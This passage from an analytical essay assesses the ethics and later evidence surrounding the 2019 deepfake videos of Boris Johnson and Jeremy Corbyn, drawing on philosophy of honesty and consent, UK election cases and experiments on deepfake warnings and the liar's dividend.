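Posters has defended the lack of an opening label, though in a discussion of his wider work. On 27 August 2020 he and Howe joined the artist Stephanie Lepp in a livestream for *Deepfakery*, a series that the human-rights group WITNESS ran with a documentary centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lepp's project *Deep Reckonings* shows powerful men confessing their failings, among them the US Supreme Court judge Brett Kavanaugh and the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. She puts a watermark on the videos and a disclaimer at both ends. Ajder and Glick report that she thinks this shows the power of the medium, because "you can know it is fake and it will still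 influence or move you". Posters prefers no opening text because he believes it weakens the videos. He also believes that part of the point of their realism is to make gatekeepers, such as social media companies, decide how to classify them.

Lepp's example shows that a labelled deepfake can still move people, but the election videos relied on surprise. A label would have given away the reveal, so Posters had a real artistic reason for leaving it off. However, viewers who stopped watching early or received a cut copy missed the reveal, and he had no way to reach them afterwards.

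The philosopher Tobias Flattery offers a test for cases like this in *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025). He says a person acts dishonestly if she intentionally distorts the facts, as she understands them, to people she can reasonably foresee in her audience. He points out that people who make deepfake films know many viewers will never see a notice in the closing credits. He says a prominent label during the fake footage would solve the problem, but almost nobody would use one because it would spoil the film.

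Flattery doesn't discuss the Johnson and Corbyn videos, but his test suits them well. Anyone who watched to the end learned that they were fake. Future Advocacy could foresee that some people would stop before then, so by Flattery's standard it was at least partly dishonest with them. He adds that a dishonest deepfake may still be morally permissible, and one that causes a few seconds of false belief for a good cause may qualify.

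The Corbyn voice that everyone mocked may have helped warn viewers that the video was fake, if de Ruiter is right about a malaria campaign in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. She thinks viewers could easily tell that the Beckham video was altered because the voices were obviously other people's. Flattery thinks the campaign probably fell short of honesty because it carried no disclosure.

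### Consent and satire

Posters did not mention in his press release whether Johnson or Corbyn had given permission to use their biometric data. The two men and their parties do not appear to have responded publicly. Critics in 2019 focused on voters and on women in pornography and mostly ignored the two politicians, so the objection about consent comes from general writing on deepfakes.

Posters considered the use of the men's data part of his message. He told Digital Trends that he wanted people to see that nobody's data was safe from surprising uses, not even that of the powerful. Getting the men's consent would have undermined that demonstration.

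Ajder and Glick's article is an excerpt from *Just Joking!*, a report on deepfakes and satire for WITNESS and the MIT centre. WITNESS's summary of the report, *¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021), leaves open whether a deepfake of a powerful person ever needs consent, whether photorealism creates a need for consent that ordinary parody doesn't have, and whether deepfakes should be banned from political campaigns. The report covers more than 70 cases. Some are strong satire of authoritarian leaders. In others, according to WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, people attacked marginalised communities and then said they were "just joking!" The election videos are closer to the satire, since their makers attacked no vulnerable group and explained themselves the same day.

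De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended, and she gives most weight to the person's objection. She starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends, and adds the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that a person *is* a body and doesn't just have one. Other people know us by our faces and voices, she argues, so a realistic fake interferes with who we are to them, even if it doesn't harm our reputation. She concludes that everyone has a right to "digital self-representation". This right forbids others to manipulate data of a person's face or voice into hyper-realistic footage that the person would object to, but it doesn't give people control over every depiction of themselves.

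By her standards, the videos do well on intent and fairly well on deception. But a party leader would almost certainly object to footage of himself endorsing his rival a month before an election, and the makers must have known it. On her account the videos were therefore probably wrong, though much less so than the pornography that is her main concern. She quotes a woman who saw herself in a deepfake and desperately wanted to say "That's not me!", whereas the fake Johnson tells viewers before the video ends that he is not the real one.

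In a 2026 article, the Oxford philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick allows artistic depiction but holds that the "algorithmic conscription of our identity" violates a specific right. On that view, Darren Altman could impersonate Johnson on stage, but using Johnson's biometric features to generate the performance would wrong Johnson, even if viewers were told it was fake.

The usual defence is that satirists don't ask permission. If leaders could refuse, they would allow only flattering satire. Johnson and Corbyn were both seeking to run the country, both could easily reply, and the makers treated them alike. These reasons probably outweigh de Ruiter's objection in this case.

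The videos would have worked better as satire if the joke had been more about the two men. The scripts tease both about their catchphrases, and Johnson about his rugby tackle, but the target was weak regulation, and the leaders were there largely to draw attention to it. Satire also depends on the audience knowing that it is a joke, and the makers hoped that some viewers wouldn't know until the reveal. Permission from both leaders wouldn't have changed that. As Flattery argues about deepfakes in general, a video can distort the facts for viewers even if the person shown consented to it.

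## What later evidence says about the dispute

The makers and their critics disagreed about whether political deepfakes would become a serious danger to British elections, and about whether showing people a fake makes them better judges of video or only more suspicious of it. Later evidence can help settle both questions.

### Deepfakes in British elections since 2019

Critics who thought the makers were exaggerating the danger were right about the 2019 election. Joe Galvin, a journalist at the social media news agency Storyful who had followed the campaign closely, told ABC News that the only people producing deepfakes were those "warning about how terrible they are" (Gallagher, 2019, *UK election suggests disinformation spread by politicians may be a bigger threat*). He couldn't see why anyone would bother with something so complex when a crude trick had the same effect.

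Will Moy, Full Fact's chief executive, said the biggest source of disinformation had been "people who are candidates to become their next government". The Conservatives had published a fake Labour manifesto and, during a leaders' debate, renamed their press account on Twitter to look like a fact-checking service. Some of the worst falsehoods did not involve video. Several prominent news organisations, relying on their sources, falsely reported that a Labour supporter had punched a Conservative aide.

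John Rentoul of The Independent thought people were overreacting and doubted that the renamed account had fooled anyone. Moy disagreed, saying parties could now reach voters without going through journalists, tailor messages to very small groups and disclose little about who had paid. Posters had been making a similar argument about micro-targeted advertising, so on that point the fact-checkers' experience of 2019 supports the artist more than it supports the think tank.

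Galvin's view that simpler tricks work just as well also has some experimental support. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a team that included the political scientist Christopher Lucas surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Deepfakes worsened people's opinion of the politician shown, but by about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack adverts. That was a good reason for a dishonest campaigner to stick with ordinary editing in 2020, but it is a weaker one once a deepfake costs almost nothing to make.

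By the 2024 general election there were more fakes, and most of them were jokes. Southern (2024) reviewed them in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, part of a collection of academic essays on the election. The best known appeared before the campaign, in October 2023, when an account called El Borto posted an AI-generated recording of Keir Starmer swearing at an aide, supposedly over a forgotten iPad. It got well over a million views, and some news outlets treated it as real before withdrawing their stories. Southern thinks any fact-checker should have been able to tell it was a prank from a quick look at the account, whose name and picture were references to *The Simpsons*.

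During the campaign, two damaging clips of Labour's Wes Streeting seem to have been made without AI, by people doing impressions of him. Another clip appeared to show the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst insulting the people he hoped to represent. Its maker used AI to alter the mouth in real footage of him and added an impressionist's voice, which is essentially how Future Advocacy had made its videos five years earlier. Southern calls it a "dumbfake", meaning a manipulated clip that nobody is supposed to believe.

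She was more concerned about the Conservatives' claim that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000, which they kept repeating in traditional media after fact-checkers had challenged it. But she also gives the makers' critics reason to worry, pointing out that a joke can become disinformation once it spreads beyond its intended audience, as the Starmer recording did.

Political fakes have since become more common, and some are less obviously jokes. The fake defection of George Freeman in October 2025 did not disclose that it was fake. The think tank Demos commissioned an online survey of 2,005 UK adults, conducted between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026). In the survey, 30% recalled coming across a deepfake or other AI-made material about a candidate or politician online in the run-up (Cooke, 2026). Demos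 concluded that deepfakes were "no longer a future threat to our democracy" (Lepper, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, 2026).

The question behind the 30% figure covered any AI-generated image of a politician, including ones that nobody could mistake for a photograph. People could report only the fakes they had recognised, so anyone who had been completely fooled would have answered no. They most often named Donald Trump, who was not a candidate in Wales. The poll is good evidence that AI-generated political material is now common, but it doesn't show how many people believed any of it.

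One party has also paid for such material. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) revealed that Advance UK, which sits to the right of Reform UK, had hired an anonymous group called the Node Project to make its main video for February's by-election in Gorton and Denton, which had nearly a quarter of a million views. The group's best-known creation is Danny Bones, a fictional white-nationalist rapper. He isn't a deepfake, because he doesn't imitate a real person, and Future Advocacy's two videos and published challenges didn't deal with invented people.

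Advance UK's candidate, Nick Buckley, also announced that he had been "endorsed" by Amelia, a purple-haired AI character. The media literacy organisation Shout Out UK had created Amelia for a government-funded video game meant to steer teenagers away from extremism, but the online far right adopted her. Critics in 2019 feared that material made to warn people would end up helping those it warned against. Amelia is a much clearer example of this than either Future Advocacy video.

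Chowdhury had urged politicians to think five or ten years ahead, and he was roughly right about how common deepfakes would become. But no deepfake is yet known to have swung a British election.

### When voice cloning replaced the impressionist

In December 2019, Chowdhury told The Big Issue that forgers would need a human performer for at least a few more years, and that forecast also held up. The Nixon film still needed a performer, but not one who could mimic Nixon. Replacing the performer required software that could read a script aloud in a particular person's voice.

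That software was good enough by 2023. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues later extended their 2022 study, *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, with the best tools of 2023. They asked 302 people to judge real and fake videos, including speeches by Trump and Joe Biden. People spotted 83% of the presidential fakes voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those voiced by software trained on the presidents' voices. Guessing would have scored 50%, so people could still often tell, but the software was now harder to detect than the actor. The fake Starmer recording also appeared in 2023, about four years after Chowdhury's forecast.

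The rest of the work became easier too. Future Advocacy had spent two months on the faces alone. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes a September 2024 experiment for which software generated a two-minute video of an actor delivering a script, using only one three-minute video of her telling an unrelated story.

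In another experiment, with 501 participants, Groh and colleagues found that people judged 57% of speeches correctly from a transcript and 86% from video with sound. People relied more on how something was said than on what was said. This supports the idea that the much-mocked Corbyn voice helped viewers recognise the video as fake.

### What a fake does to people who know it is fake

Future Advocacy relied on the reveal in each video to undo the false endorsement. Recent experiments suggest that disclosure removes only part of a deepfake's influence, although none tested a joke video that includes its own disclosure.

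*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness said the driver was Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Around half of these viewers had first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. The warning made viewers less inclined to think Whittaker guilty, but they were still more inclined to think so than people who had seen no video.

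In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the unfavourable introduction cut the video's effect by only about half.

Whittaker was fictional and participants had little other information about him, whereas British voters had known Johnson and Corbyn for years. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a fake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said before. A party leader endorsing his opponent is a very clear contradiction.

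A study led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam is a closer match because it used real politicians. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes how his team followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults over a week in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a fake Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. Some of the Dutch saw a fake Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech. As in the British videos, voice actors supplied the voices and the message was very out of character.

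Viewers mostly doubted the videos but thought less of the politicians anyway, and the drop was largest among people who had liked them. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore their opinion of the politicians. By the end of the week, most of this effect had faded. Future Advocacy released its videos a month before polling day, and endorsing a rival is much less offensive than excusing a riot, so any similar effect on Johnson or Corbyn had probably faded by the time people voted.

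Clark and Lewandowsky published three experiments in January 2026. In the first two, Americans watched a video in which a man called John Carter appeared to confess to taking a bribe. In the first experiment, 75 people were told beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and 53% of them still concluded from it that he was guilty. In a comparison group of 100 people, who saw a version with noise covering the confession, 12% did. Among the 52 warned viewers who said they believed the video was fake, the proportion was almost the same as in the whole warned group.

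The second experiment, with 275 people, compared different warnings. Without a warning, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake judged Carter guilty because of it. The figure was 62.5% after a general reminder that deepfakes exist and 47.1% after a warning about that particular video. The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used a deepfake of a vegan influencer appearing to admit eating meat. A specific warning reduced the share of people convinced by the deepfake from 87.5% to 56%.

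These results seem to support Stephanie Lepp's view that a deepfake can influence people who know it is fake. But the design has a limitation, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Carter was a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, so someone who answered that he was guilty may simply have been following the story, in which a confession was the only clue. Viewers of the fake Johnson video, by contrast, did not have to rely on the video alone to judge whether he really wanted Corbyn to win.

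### Calling real footage fake

Critics also worried about the liar's dividend. The experiments disagree about whether politicians can collect it when the evidence against them is on video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling genuine footage a deepfake. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited in Germany and mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 after lying and 2.97 after apologising, while the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the lie were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the footage.

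The comparison makes lying look more effective than it is, because a politician who apologizes admits to having been drunk at work. According to the study's figures, only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from viewers' greater belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may just reflect the damage done by the admission. A third group of viewers, shown no response from the politician, would have helped to separate the two effects.

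Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) included silence among the responses they tested in *The Liar's Dividend*. Across five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving four politicians and then read the politician's supposed response. Claiming that the story was fake won back support when people had read about the scandal. It mostly failed with the 3,467 participants who saw video, although in one study politicians discredited the video by blaming their opponents and rallying their own side.

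The study by Schiff and colleagues has by far the larger sample and the better comparison, so its results are more reliable, at least for the period it covers. Grohmann and colleagues object that many participants already knew the clips, which would have made the clips harder to deny. People may also have come to trust video less since then.

Neither team tested the critics' allegation that watching an awareness video makes a later lie more believable, and neither found that false claims of fakery directly lowered general trust in the media.

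### Warnings and distrust

An awareness campaign could do harm even if no politician took advantage of it, by teaching people to doubt everything. The research on warnings is mostly unfavourable to the makers of the videos, and one of them seems to have co-written some of it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) has four authors, including Areeq Chowdhury of the Royal Society, who is almost certainly the man who had presented the 2019 campaign to the press.

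An experiment with 1,093 people in the UK used one of Chris Ume's Tom Cruise deepfakes. Without any warning, people who saw the deepfake among four genuine clips were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw only genuine clips (34.1%). Another group learned in advance that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% of them picked only the deepfake, and nearly half chose more than one clip.

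Among people who picked only one clip as fake, roughly 40% must have been right, twice the rate expected from guessing. But a warning that leads so many people to reject genuine footage is a poor defence. Lewis and colleagues conclude that viewers will have to rely on someone else to tell them what is real. This fits Future Advocacy's request for better detection better than its attempt to educate the public.

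Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effect of a warning like the campaign's. In 2020 they showed 1,396 Americans a video of a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of the actor and half saw a deepfake. Some of the videos had a short warning above them that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, so it made people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

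In a second study, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning increased the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made people less likely to believe that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. Similarly, Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder about deepfakes made people less willing to rely on a real confession.

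This is the best evidence for the complaint that the stunt undermined faith in video. Its main weakness is that the researchers asked their questions only minutes after people saw the clip, so they don't know how long the suspicion lasts. Someone who saw the fake Corbyn may have watched the news as usual the next day. The warning also sat directly above the clip, where a viewer could easily take it as a hint.

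Teaching people to spot deepfakes may also work better than alarming them. In an article in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games each improved people's ability to spot AI-generated video and audio of politicians. The BBC's film about how the Johnson and Corbyn videos were made came closer to this kind of teaching than the videos themselves did.

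The experiment most like the stunt is also the oldest. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voices a fake Barack Obama. The fake Obama insults Donald Trump before Peele appears and explains the trick. Like the stunt, the video has an impressionist, a famous politician, a joke and a late reveal. Some people in a representative British sample saw the whole video, and others saw clips that stopped before Peele appeared.

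The people who saw the cut clips were more often unsure whether Obama had said the words. Vaccari and Chadwick found that the fakes were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. The reveal therefore seems to help viewers who reach it, and dr elmyra was right to worry about copies without it.

Ternovski and colleagues point out that only 4.1% of Vaccari and Chadwick's sample had seen Peele's video before, although it had millions of views on both Facebook and YouTube. If the Johnson and Corbyn videos reached a similar share of the public, they can't have done much to weaken people's trust in video or to educate them.
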